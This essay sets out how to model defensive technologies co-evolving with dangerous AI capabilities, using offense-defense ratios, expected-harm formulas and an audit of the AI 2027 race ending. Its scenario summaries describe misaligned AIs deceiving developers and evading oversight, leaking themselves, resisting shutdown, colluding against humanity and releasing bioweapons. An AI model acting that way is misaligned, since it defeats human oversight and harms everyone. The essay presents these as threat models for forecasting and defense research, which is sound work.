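# Modeling how defensive technologies co-evolve with dangerous AI capabilities

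## Why a forecast of danger needs a forecast of defense

Attackers and defenders both use AI systems to search software for security flaws. In 2025, Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that looks for unreported flaws, reportedly stopped attackers who were trying to exploit one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the case in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI. They also report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the flaws in real software. Whether such a tool makes a given program safer depends largely on who runs it first and how fast the program's owner fixes the flaws it finds.

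Many forecasts of AI danger make a *fixed-defense argument*, which projects growth in a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computers or designing a pathogen, while holding defenses at their present level. Critics have accused forecasts including *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, of relying on this argument. Holding defenses fixed is sometimes right. If a capability will spread within months and the matching defense takes ten years to build, the world will have to face it with today's defenses. But leaving defense out of a forecast amounts to predicting that defenses won't change, so the forecaster has to argue for that prediction.

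The alternative is to forecast attack and defense together. *Co-evolution* means that the two change over the same period and that each affects the other's progress. Two separate growth curves would leave out those effects. Bengio and colleagues warn that work on defensive AI may speed up offense too, since a tool that finds flaws for repair can also help attackers find them. Defenders, in turn, learn something each time they catch an attacker.

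To describe who has the advantage, analysts borrow a term from the study of war. The *offense-defense balance* is what an attack costs compared with the cost of defending against it, for a stated attacker, target and aim. As a ratio:

balance = cost of the attack ÷ cost of the defense

A balance above one favors the defender, and one below one favors the attacker. If a criminal group must spend $20,000 to steal a hospital's patient records and the hospital must spend $100,000 to stop it, the balance is the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, or 0.2. If AI cuts both costs to a quarter, the balance is still 0.2, but anyone with $5,000 can attempt the theft, so there may be many more attempts. More hospitals may also be able to afford the defense, which now costs $25,000. The ratio doesn't show which effect is larger, and this is only one of the problems with measuring the balance.

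Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the same AI system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another. They still expect attackers to have a natural advantage in many cases, because exploiting one existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything.

### Where a defense acts

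"Defense" covers very different measures, and a model that treats them as one will go wrong. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by where they act in a causal chain. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it harmfully, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Society can intervene before each step. The paper's running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends fraudulent messages tailored to particular employees. A company can hide its staff's contact details (avoidance). It can train staff to spot the messages and let very few of them open sensitive files (defense, in a narrow sense). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that anything a thief steals to sell is partly worthless (remedy).

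Bernardi and colleagues argue that the early links will become harder to control. Training GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The cheaper a capability gets, the more people a government would have to watch to contain it. They therefore argue for *adaptation*, which means reducing the expected harm from a capability while taking as given how far it has spread. This approach holds the capability fixed and lets the defenses change, the reverse of a fixed-defense argument. It is a good way to isolate what a defense contributes, but a co-evolution model has to let both change.

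For modeling, five places on the chain are enough. Most of the examples below come from Bengio and colleagues.

| Where the defense acts | Category of Bernardi and colleagues | Against a cyberattack | Against a biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the capability from attackers | Development and diffusion | Releasing a model only to vetted users | Filters that block weapons-related requests to a model |
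| Preventing an attack | Avoidance or defense | Multi-factor authentication; early repair of flaws | Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences |
| Detecting it | Varies | Software that flags unusual activity | Early-detection networks for outbreaks |
| Limiting the damage | Remedy | Dividing a network so that an infection stays in one part | Contact tracing and quarantine |
| Recovering | Remedy | Restoring systems from offline backups | Stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics |

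Bernardi and colleagues split detection between two categories, putting the detection of intrusions under avoidance and the detection of AI-generated content under defense. A model should treat detection separately because detection reduces harm only if someone can act on the warning.

Bengio and colleagues use a coarser division, into measures that help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. Adapting means changing things so that the next shock does less harm. This turns the table into a cycle, because what defenders learn from one attack affects how much harm the next one does. Some measures, such as procedures for responding to cyber incidents, are fairly mature, but Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most of them work against AI-enabled threats.

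A defense also has to be in use before it protects anyone. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks meant to prevent unauthorized use. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that the military resented the locks, took years to adopt them, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. A modeler who counted the locks as working from the date they were ordered would have overestimated how well the weapons were protected at that time.

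### Steering the order of inventions

If defenses and dangers both arrive over time, people might try to change which comes first. Sandberg finds an early precedent in the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare in the hope of making aggression impractical. The modern idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who doubted in *Existential Risks* (2002) that any ban on a commercially attractive technology could be completely effective. He argued that people can influence the speed of development and perhaps the sequence. He therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. With nanotechnology, for instance, defenses should be in place before many independent powers acquire the means of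 attack. Bostrom classed advances that help both sides equally as neutral for security, at least outside the hands of responsible countries, though the hospital example gives some reason to doubt that.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators. The proposal works only if someone can predict how a technology will affect risk and can change its timing. They conclude that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg's account of Pyotr Ufimtsev shows how prediction can fail. Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it in the stealth bomber project.

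Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, brought the idea to a much wider public with *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay that Fortune (2023) presented as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin's label was "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. The sense that matters for modeling is *defensive acceleration*, the policy of speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before or alongside the dangers they counter. The startup incubator Entrepreneur First then set up a program for companies working on such technologies, according to the introduction to Buterin's interview with 80,000 Hours.

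The objection Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They replied that building good defenses might work over half a century, but if AI matches humans in three years and far surpasses them in another three, someone must also slow the dangerous part. Buterin accepted much of this in *d/acc* (2025), which proposes legal liability first and, if that is too weak, a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. This restores the "slow down" half of Bostrom's definition. The remaining dispute is mostly about how soon the danger will come, how long the defenses will take, and how much a delay would help.

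### Cancel, reduce or amplify

Defense can change a forecast of danger in three ways, and a simple formula keeps them apart. Let *N* be the number of attacks attempted in a year, *s* the share that succeed, and *d* the average damage from a success after recovery. Then

expected harm = *N* × *s* × *d*

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that attackers make 100 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage. Expected harm is then $10 million a year. If AI makes attacks cheap enough that attempts rise to 500 a year, and defenses stay fixed so that 10% still succeed, the forecast rises to $50 million a year.

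Defense *cancels* the danger if it brings expected harm back to the starting level or below, which here would require the success rate to fall to 2%. It *reduces* the danger if harm ends up between the starting level and the fixed-defense forecast. At a success rate of 5%, for example, expected harm is $25 million, two and a half times the starting level. Defense *amplifies* the danger if harm ends up above the fixed-defense forecast. Suppose defenders publish a flaw-finding tool that lowers the success rate to 8%, but attackers also use it and attempts rise to 800. Expected harm is then $64 million, even though defenders stop a larger share of attacks than before.

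Each result holds for a stated period. A tool may help attackers for a year, until most owners have repaired the flaws it finds. Such a tool may amplify the danger in the first year and cancel it by the third. People who disagree about whether a defense "works" may be thinking of different years.

### What a model adds

Intuition readily suggests mechanisms but is a poor guide to how much each one matters. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on how fast to scale up a risky technology, the technology starts in a bad state and moves to a good one when someone finds a way to mitigate its harms, which happens at a rate λ. This rate may fall as use grows, because harms at large scale are harder to mitigate. If λ is 0.2 a year, the chance of a fix within three years is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. If wide deployment halves λ, the chance drops to about 26%. In this case, growth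 in the danger holds back the defense. There is reason to expect the reverse with flaw-finding AI, because wider access also gives more defenders a better tool. Both effects are plausible, so we need an estimate of λ to tell which one prevails.

A model can show that a policy that looks safe may increase risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules for pacing AI development, including one that puts a ceiling on risk. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the model's main version, the ceiling raises the risk of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. Weak research forces a longer slowdown, and a lower monthly risk can add up to more danger over a longer period. For example, a risk of 2% a month comes to about 21% over one year, while 1% a month comes to about 30% over three years. The paper's exact figures deserve little trust, because the model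 assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and the comparison also depends on how one scales the hazard. The useful finding is that the ceiling's effect depends on research productivity, to a degree few people would have guessed.

To build such a model, a modeler first identifies what the risk argument holds fixed. The modeler then chooses an attack, a defender and a measure of success, and estimates how each development would change the probability of the others. The next step is to model what each side spends, how fast attackers find and exploit flaws, how fast defenders find and repair them, and how long a finished defense takes to reach the people it should protect. After that, the modeler looks for defenses that rely on the same AI and could therefore fail together. The modeler uses data from cybersecurity and biology to set the model's numerical values, and tests whether the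 model would have predicted past shifts between attack and defense.

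## Finding what a risk argument holds fixed

Building a co-evolution model starts with finding what an existing argument assumes about defense, which few arguments state outright. A modeler can identify these assumptions by writing the argument as a chain of premises, listing the actors and technologies each premise depends on, and marking whether the argument treats each one as changing or fixed over the forecast period.

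The argument that AI will soon let criminals steal most hospitals' patient records needs four premises: AI gets better at finding flaws in software, criminals get hold of that AI, hospitals keep running software with those flaws, and hospital staff fail to notice the intruders. In this argument, the AI and criminals' access to it change, while the hospitals' software and ability to spot intruders stay fixed. That may be correct, since many hospitals are slow to update their software, but stating that assumption explicitly lets someone check it. Any defense the argument leaves out also counts as held fixed.

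### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a good scenario to practice on because it gives specific dates and numbers. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors published it in April 2025 with two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its AI research and produces Agent-4, an AI that is *misaligned*, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers meant to give it. In October 2027, the committee overseeing the company sees evidence of this and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In 2030, an AI that has inherited Agent-4's goals kills humanity.

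| Step in the argument | What moves | What stands still or drops out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain automates AI research in 2027 | Its AI, from superhuman coding to superintelligence in nine months | Other American AI companies, which disappear from the story |
| The AI is misaligned and nobody stops it | Its skill at deceiving people | The older AIs that monitor it, which are soon obsolete |
| Governments give it control of industry and weapons in 2028 | Robot production, which reaches a million a month; drones; missile interceptors | Human institutions' ability to refuse |
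| The American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, in 2029 | The power of the combined system | Any rival to it |
| Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 | Weapon design; medicine, which cures most diseases | Clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks |

Some defenses in the scenario improve, so it is not a fixed-defense argument throughout. OpenBrain uses one AI to check the next, and in September 2027 the checks catch Agent-4 working against the company. Armies build bird-sized drones to hunt insect-sized ones. The gap is in the last row, where medicine advances rapidly but nothing makes it harder for a new pathogen to spread through a city.

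In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin objected that the scenario's leading AI gains "godlike" powers while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly where they are. An infographic in the scenario has cancer and aging cured by 2029, and people able to upload their minds to computers. Buterin argued that a world that can do this should also be able to filter its air, kill germs with ultraviolet lamps, test continuously for unknown viruses and strengthen people's immune systems, which together might cut the spread of airborne disease tenfold or more. He agreed that installing all this quickly might be unrealistic in today's world, but argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

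Buterin argued that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking at all. He didn't claim that humans would win such a war cleanly. If he is right, a defense that lowers the success rate *s* in the formula for expected harm may also lower the number of attempts *N*.

He named three conditions that his defenses depend on:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, including protection against pathogens and drones, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
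- Consensus-1 can't hack every other country's or city's defenses and shut them down at once.
- Consensus-1 doesn't control the information environment so fully that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

Buterin thought the condition about local control could go either way, depending on whether governments build their own systems or all rely on one supplier. He was more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. He conceded that an attacker who alone has a superintelligent tool for finding software flaws will find many, but argued that once developers have such tools too, they can remove the flaws before releasing the software. He proposed countering manipulation by giving people an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. Protecting politicians, civil servants and key programmers might be enough, since the scenario's decisive events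 fit within one election cycle.

### Who controls the defenders

Kokotajlo answered in comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), his repost of the essay. He saw no contradiction between a cure for cancer and a lack of defenses. In the 2028 he imagined, the leading AI companies absorb, partner with or crush their competitors, so nearly all new technology comes from the AIs of OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The AIs that cure cancer would also have to design the air filters, and they would have no reason to design ones that could stop their own attack. People also could not rely on a loyal personal AI, because in the race ending nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

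This is a good answer, but it depends on a premise that the race ending never states. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the text doesn't discuss a merger of the American companies. His answer also shows that marking each technology as "moves" or "stands still" is not enough. A technology can advance quickly and still be useless to the defenders because the attacker controls it, so each one also needs a mark for who controls it. In the race ending, medicine moves, but misaligned AIs control it. Buterin assumed that somebody else would have the second-strongest AI.

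Kokotajlo granted that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could foil any particular attack, bioweapons included, but he thought a six-month lead was probably too large to overcome. The pace of research in the scenario helps explain why. By September 2027, OpenBrain's AIs make a year's worth of ordinary progress in AI algorithms every week. At that pace, a rival six months behind would be 26 years of ordinary progress behind, although the scenario predicts that research will hit limits well before that. The stronger AI could think of an attack that the defenders had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures.

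Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. At least one of them would still need a trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of making it trustworthy to take more than three months. The scenario already includes a close rival, DeepCent, which is only two or three months behind in late 2027, but its AI is also misaligned and makes a deal with OpenBrain's AI.

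The researcher Tom Davidson replied in the same thread that a six-month delay "seems fine", because both an AI takeover and a broad rollout of physical infrastructure would take years. The scenario's dates show when he would be right. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030, about 30 months later. A trustworthy rival that reaches the same level six months after OpenBrain has 24 months left. Suppose it needs *T* months to fit out the world's buildings:

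- If *T* is under 24, the defense is ready despite the lag.
- If *T* is between 24 and 30, the lag makes the defense late.
- If *T* is over 30, the defense would have been late even without the lag.

Six months matters only in the middle case. This is a strong point in Davidson's favor for filters and lamps, but a much weaker one for hacking and persuasion, where an AI can use a new advantage within days.

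The calculation also holds the date of the attack fixed. Consensus-1 picks that date, and in the scenario it waits unusually long because waiting improves its odds. If it saw defenses going up, it might strike sooner, with fewer robots and a greater risk of failure, or it might abandon the attack. A co-evolution model has to let the attacker change its plans in response to defenses.

A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), shortens OpenBrain's lead, so that two American companies start 2027 only one month behind. One company's AI helps test Agent-4 and becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and it later leaks itself across the internet. The close rival therefore helps with detection but doesn't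 contain the danger. We can't tell how much of this is due to the shorter lead, because the scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the government more competent, and has Agent-4 resist being shut down. The researcher Lukas Finnveden also warned, in the thread with Kokotajlo, that if all the competing AIs were misaligned, they might join forces against humanity and divide the spoils.

Kokotajlo and Buterin also had different ideas of success. Kokotajlo accepted that Buterin's three conditions might prevent a sudden, total victory by the AI, but not that they would stop it from winning a longer war. Even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built in the world's two largest economies.

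### A defense that nobody builds

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, running to about 2035: a page on the defenses people could start on now, a page on where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and up to three pages on how the misaligned AIs then fail to take over. He predicted that the writer would get stuck on practical questions, such as who would build and deploy the tools that help officials resist an AI's persuasion. Kokotajlo thought nobody could do this before 2028, and that by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining whoever tried.

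It is fair to ask who would put the defenses in place, because Buterin makes a good case that they are possible but says much less about their deployment. Assuming that a defense exists without saying who builds it, pays for it and installs it can distort a forecast as badly as the opposite error of holding defense fixed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, raised a related doubt in the thread. He hadn't yet read Buterin's essay and was addressing anyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked where the AI was that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, the delusions that some people develop in long conversations with chatbots, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily in defenses against the next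 threat before it arrives. If Yudkowsky is right, a modeler can't assume that a defense will arrive on time just because someone could build it.

Defenders do sometimes adopt new tools. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them, including attackers. Defenders made them a core part of their work, with funding largely from the cyberdefense industry. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the wider history was painful at times, noting that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

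The difference between the two cases may come from who had a reason to act. A software company owns the flawed program, loses money when criminals exploit it, and can send its customers an update. No one is in quite the same position with a person whose delusions are getting worse. If that is the explanation, a modeler can't assume that defense generally keeps up or generally lags, and has to look at the incentives for each defense.

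*AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". A modeler can count this as a budget, but still has to estimate what it will buy and when.

A defensive technology can be harder to install than to invent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "patch lag" in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, where operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years or decades. Some systems have to run without interruption, some use software whose developer has gone out of business, and others have to stay compatible with old equipment. The systems that need protection are also changing. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone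 can safeguard it.

### What each side would do about it

Beliefs about defense influence which policies people favor, but don't fully determine them. Buterin, who puts great weight on defense, still wants to slow the arrival of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He also supports alignment research and rules that make AI companies more transparent. He disagrees with much of the AI safety field about concentration of power. If defense fails mainly when one actor gets far ahead, racing to beat China and restricting openly released models both become riskier. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo agreed with him about open models and the danger of a single dominant AI, but was less sure about armor. He pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible.

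In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, and proposed *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, as a main defense. In a later essay, they argue against relying on *nonproliferation*, keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Openly released models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so restrictions delay wide access by a few months at most. They would use that time for AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and for better screening of synthetic biology orders. They admit that this takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government's record is "underwhelming". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor,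 Bommasani and Narayanan still called resilience the most neglected part of a broad set of defenses.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers to keep the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure, because a pathogen can copy itself faster than researchers can develop a cure, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. They cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s American program to intercept nuclear missiles, which failed to produce an impenetrable shield despite heavy spending. They propose keeping advanced AI chips and weapons-capable models away from terrorists, and having the great powers deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such project. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments can control chips much as they controlled uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck.

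Barnett and Scher (2025) are even more pessimistic in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on extinction risk from AI. They argue that defensive technologies would have to arrive quickly and work in every relevant domain. Threats of retaliation won't stop a suicide terrorist, so defenders would have to block each weapon. They accept that defensive acceleration may avoid some risks, but call relying on it reckless. They want governments to build an "Off Switch" and eventually use it for a worldwide halt. The switch would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development.

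Requiring defense to work everywhere is very demanding. Suppose there are ten domains in which an attack could kill everyone, and defenders have a 95% chance of securing each one, independently of the others. The chance of securing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For less extreme harms, the same defenses would be a great success, because securing nine domains out of ten might prevent most of the damage. This explains part of the disagreement between Kapoor and Narayanan, who mostly discuss criminals and terrorists misusing AI, and Barnett and Scher, who are also trying to rule out human extinction caused by AI itself.

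The same check applies to the policy arguments. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that AI will get better at finding software flaws but that patches will keep lagging behind. AI might reduce some of that lag by rewriting software whose developer has disappeared, though it can't easily help a power station that has no convenient time to shut down for patching. Kapoor and Narayanan make a *fixed-offense argument*, which needs as much justification as a fixed-defense one. They point out that a biological attack takes materials, specialized equipment and hands-on skill as well as information, but their case weakens if AI makes these other requirements easier to acquire too.

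### An audit list

These questions apply to any scenario, whether it is frightening or reassuring:

1. What are the premises, in order and with dates, and which actors and technologies does each depend on?
2. Which of these move and which stand still, counting anything the argument leaves out as standing still?
3. What is the reason for each "stands still"? Could the same advances in AI remove that obstacle?
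4. Who controls each technology that moves? Could the attacker withhold or sabotage it?
5. Who builds each defense, who pays for it, who installs it, and by what date?
6. How far behind the attacker are the defenders, and would closing that gap change the outcome?
7. How would the attacker respond on seeing the defense go up?
8. Does "success" mean preventing the attack, surviving it, or winning the conflict that follows?

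## Choosing the attack, the defender and the measure

Once a modeler knows which defenses a risk argument leaves out, they must decide what counts as a successful defense, and that choice can change which side seems to be winning. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 contests between two teams of AI agents. Each team had 15 minutes to defend one computer while attacking the other team's identical one. The attacking agents broke in 13 times out of 46 (28.3%), while the defending agents repaired at least one flaw 25 times (54.3%), a statistically significant lead. But the defenders succeeded only 11 times (23.9%) if the computer's services also had to keep running, and 7 times (15.2%) if they also had to prevent any break-in. Under both stricter tests, the difference was no longer significant.

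The agents ran on a model from May 2025, so the contests are weak evidence of who is ahead now. The problem of definition remains, because repairing a flaw and breaking in aren't opposites. If a computer has two flaws, the defender can repair one and the attacker can break in through the other in the same match.

Whether AI favors offense or defense depends on the attacker, the target, the aim and the scale. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) narrows the question to "trailing-edge" organizations, which are slow to adopt good security. They may lose ground to the same criminals that a large bank now finds easier to stop. A single score for AI capability can't show which side gains, because attackers and defenders may need different things from an AI. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that one model may be slightly better at finding flaws, which may help attackers, while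 another is better at fixing them or spotting intruders.

### An older dispute about war

Scholars of war have argued over this concept for decades. Robert Jervis proposed in 1978 that countries compete more fiercely for security when technology or geography makes attack cheap and effective. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, ranked that article among the most influential in the field in 25 years. Jervis separated two questions: how much a country must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether, with the forces it already has, it is better off striking first or waiting. The first mostly affects arms races, and the second affects how dangerous a crisis becomes.

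Van Evera (1998) argued in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. He suggested two measures of this: the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a country with similar resources, and the advantage in resources the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. He also used "offense dominant" loosely, for any period when attack was easier than usual, because conquering is almost never easier than defending. If conquest normally costs three times as much as defense and now costs twice as much, defense is still cheaper, but Van Evera could call the period offense dominant. Two people can therefore disagree about who has the advantage just because they use different baselines.

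Jack Levy concluded in 1984 that the offense-defense balance was too vague a concept to be useful in theoretical analysis. Some writers meant the ease of taking territory, others the type of weapon or the incentive to strike first. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann answered this complaint in 1998 by defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. They applied it to particular pairs of countries and assumed that each side uses its forces as well as it can. That assumption needs care in a model of AI risk, because an understaffed hospital may get much less protection from its security budget than it could.

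A specific question can get a useful answer. For example, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda use criteria from Glaser and Kaufmann to ask whether drones help Taiwan defend itself against China. They conclude that drones can help by wearing down an invading force and complicating its supply lines, if Taiwan buys them at a reasonable cost, can keep producing them and adapts its military doctrine.

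We can't infer how often attacks will happen or how bad they will be from the balance alone, even when it is well defined. Fearon objected that easy conquest might make governments more cautious, because they could then lose everything in a war. Van Evera found the logic sound but knew of very few leaders who had reasoned that way. A criminal group on another continent has even less reason to, since its victims are unlikely to conquer it. *The Offense-Defense Balance and the Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2021) presents a model in which countries do best under a large defensive advantage and worst under an intermediate offensive advantage, where they pay for large armies and any wars they fight are long and destructive. A very large offensive advantage makes war likely but shorter and less destructive. A shift toward defense can therefore increase harm before it reduces it,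 which is one reason that war deaths are a poor measure of the balance.

### When either side could strike first

Two rival countries could each attack the other, so describing their conflict takes two ratios, while one is enough for a city and a bioterrorist because the city never tries to start an outbreak at the bioterrorist's home. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* (2026), from the blog The Course Correct, shows how to combine the two ratios, using invented countries. Countryland must spend three times as much to seize half of mountainous Nationplace as Nationplace spends to stop it, a balance of 3:1. The balance is only 1:1 for seizing all of Nationplace, because its small population can't cover the whole country. Making the smaller invasion a little harder might tempt Countryland to try the larger one.

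In the other direction, Nationplace can take half of Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would have to spend on defense, a balance of 1:6. The *compound balance*, which the essay takes from Glaser and Kaufmann, is the product of the two:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

A result below one favors offense. Each dollar Nationplace spends on attack forces Countryland to spend $6 on defense, while each dollar Nationplace spends on defense forces Countryland to spend $3 on attack. Each dollar Countryland spends on attack forces Nationplace to spend about 33 cents on defense, while each dollar Countryland spends on defense offsets about 17 cents of Nationplace's attack spending. For both countries, a dollar spent on attack offsets twice as much of the other's spending as a dollar spent on defense, so the essay concludes that both have an incentive to strike.

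This conclusion is a little too strong. The two ratios compare each country's spending with its rival's, but a government may care more about how its own costs of attack and defense compare. Suppose Nationplace would pay $1 billion to defend itself and $2 billion to attack, while Countryland would pay $12 billion to defend itself and $3 billion to attack. The balances are still 3:1 and 1:6, but now only Countryland would save money by attacking. A compound balance below one guarantees that at least one country can attack for less than its own defense would cost, but not that both can. It also leaves out the advantage of surprise, which Jervis treated separately.

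### A wall that makes a weapon safer to use

In the essay, Countryland then builds enormous walls along its borders. Nationplace's attack becomes so expensive that the 1:6 balance rises to 1:1 and the compound balance to 3:1, and both countries would now rather defend.

A third country, Stateground, has a secret stock of highly contagious pathogens. It has never used them against Countryland because the disease would spread back across the border, and it can't afford the biodefenses to protect its own people. The walls would now keep infected people from crossing back. The compound balance between Countryland and Stateground might now be 1:50, heavily in favor of offense. The story depends on the walls stopping people from crossing, as the essay acknowledges, and an alliance with Stateground might remove the danger altogether. But it shows how a purely defensive structure can remove what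 was holding an attacker back.

To judge whether the region is safer overall, the essay tentatively suggests taking the geometric mean of the compound balances, which gives √(3 × 1/50), or about 1:4 in favor of offense. It leaves the right method open, and the geometric mean has a problem: adding safer neighbors can change the result even if no threat has shrunk. If Countryland had three more neighbors, each with a balance of 3:1, the geometric mean of all five balances would be about 1.1:1, slightly in favor of defense, although Stateground's pathogens would be as dangerous as before. An ordinary average is worse because its result also depends on which way up the ratios are written. The average of 3 and 1/50 is about 1.5, which favors defense, but the average of the inverted ratios, 1/3 and 50, is about 25, which favors offense.

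The essay mentions two alternatives. One is to issue a warning if any single conflict passes some threshold, because a rogue AI might exploit that conflict. This would flag Stateground however many peaceful neighbors there are, but it would also flag conflicts in which the attack is easy and almost harmless, such as defacing a website. The other is to weight each conflict by the harm it could do. That works better, but a modeler who has estimated the harm from each conflict can add up the estimates and doesn't need an average balance.

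### Attacks that move somewhere else

A defense can also send attackers to another target. Suppose a criminal group is choosing between two hospitals. Attacking the larger one offers a 10% chance of a $2 million ransom, worth $200,000 on average. Attacking the smaller one offers a 12% chance of $1.5 million, worth $180,000. If the larger hospital halves the group's chance of success, the group attacks the smaller one instead. The larger hospital avoids an expected loss of $200,000, but the two hospitals' combined expected loss falls by only $20,000.

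In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) argues that this gives organizations a reason to spend too much on private defense. Sharing signs of attack with one another would protect everyone, but organizations spend too little on it because each gets only a small part of the benefit. Bono presents this as an economic argument that goes beyond what the paper's model proves.

Criminals also choose targets by what they can earn, which may have little to do with the damage they cause. In general, if a defense deters an attack with expected harm *h*, and there is a chance *r* that the attacker turns to a target where the expected harm is *h′*, then

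net benefit = *h* − *r* × *h′*

For the two hospitals, *r* is 1, so almost none of the benefit is left. If *r* were one quarter, the new target would have to suffer four times the harm to cancel it.

Attackers may change their method as well as their target. CREST's *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures* includes a study of Rotterdam's port, where cocaine traffickers relied more on port employees after security was tightened. The employees got them past checks or supplied access cards. In another study, vehicle theft, robbery and bicycle theft rose after people installed anti-burglary devices. Bono expects attackers with a lot at stake, such as a state targeting important infrastructure, to switch to simpler methods and keep going. This switch still helps the defender if the simpler methods are weaker.

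Blocked attacks don't always reappear somewhere else. Criminologists find displacement in only a minority of cases, and about as often they find that nearby places nobody set out to protect become safer too. However, most of that evidence comes from physical crime. An online attacker doesn't have to travel to a new target, so *r* may be higher online.

### Four measures of the same defense

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that harms become less likely and less severe when the balance shifts toward defense. Often they do, but either change can happen without the other.

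In a hypothetical example, ten clinics each run their own computers. Every year, each clinic has a 10% chance, independent of the others, of an attack that shuts it down and does $1 million in damage. An attack costs the criminals $20,000, and preventing it would cost a clinic $50,000. The clinics then move everything to one shared data center. Breaking into it costs $1 million, protecting it costs $500,000, and the chance of a successful attack is only 2% a year. But a successful attack shuts down all ten clinics at once and does $40 million in damage, because patients have nowhere else to go.

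| Measure | Ten separate systems | One data center |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of attack ÷ cost of defense | 0.4 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one success in a year | 65% | 2% |
| Expected harm in a year | $1 million | $0.8 million |
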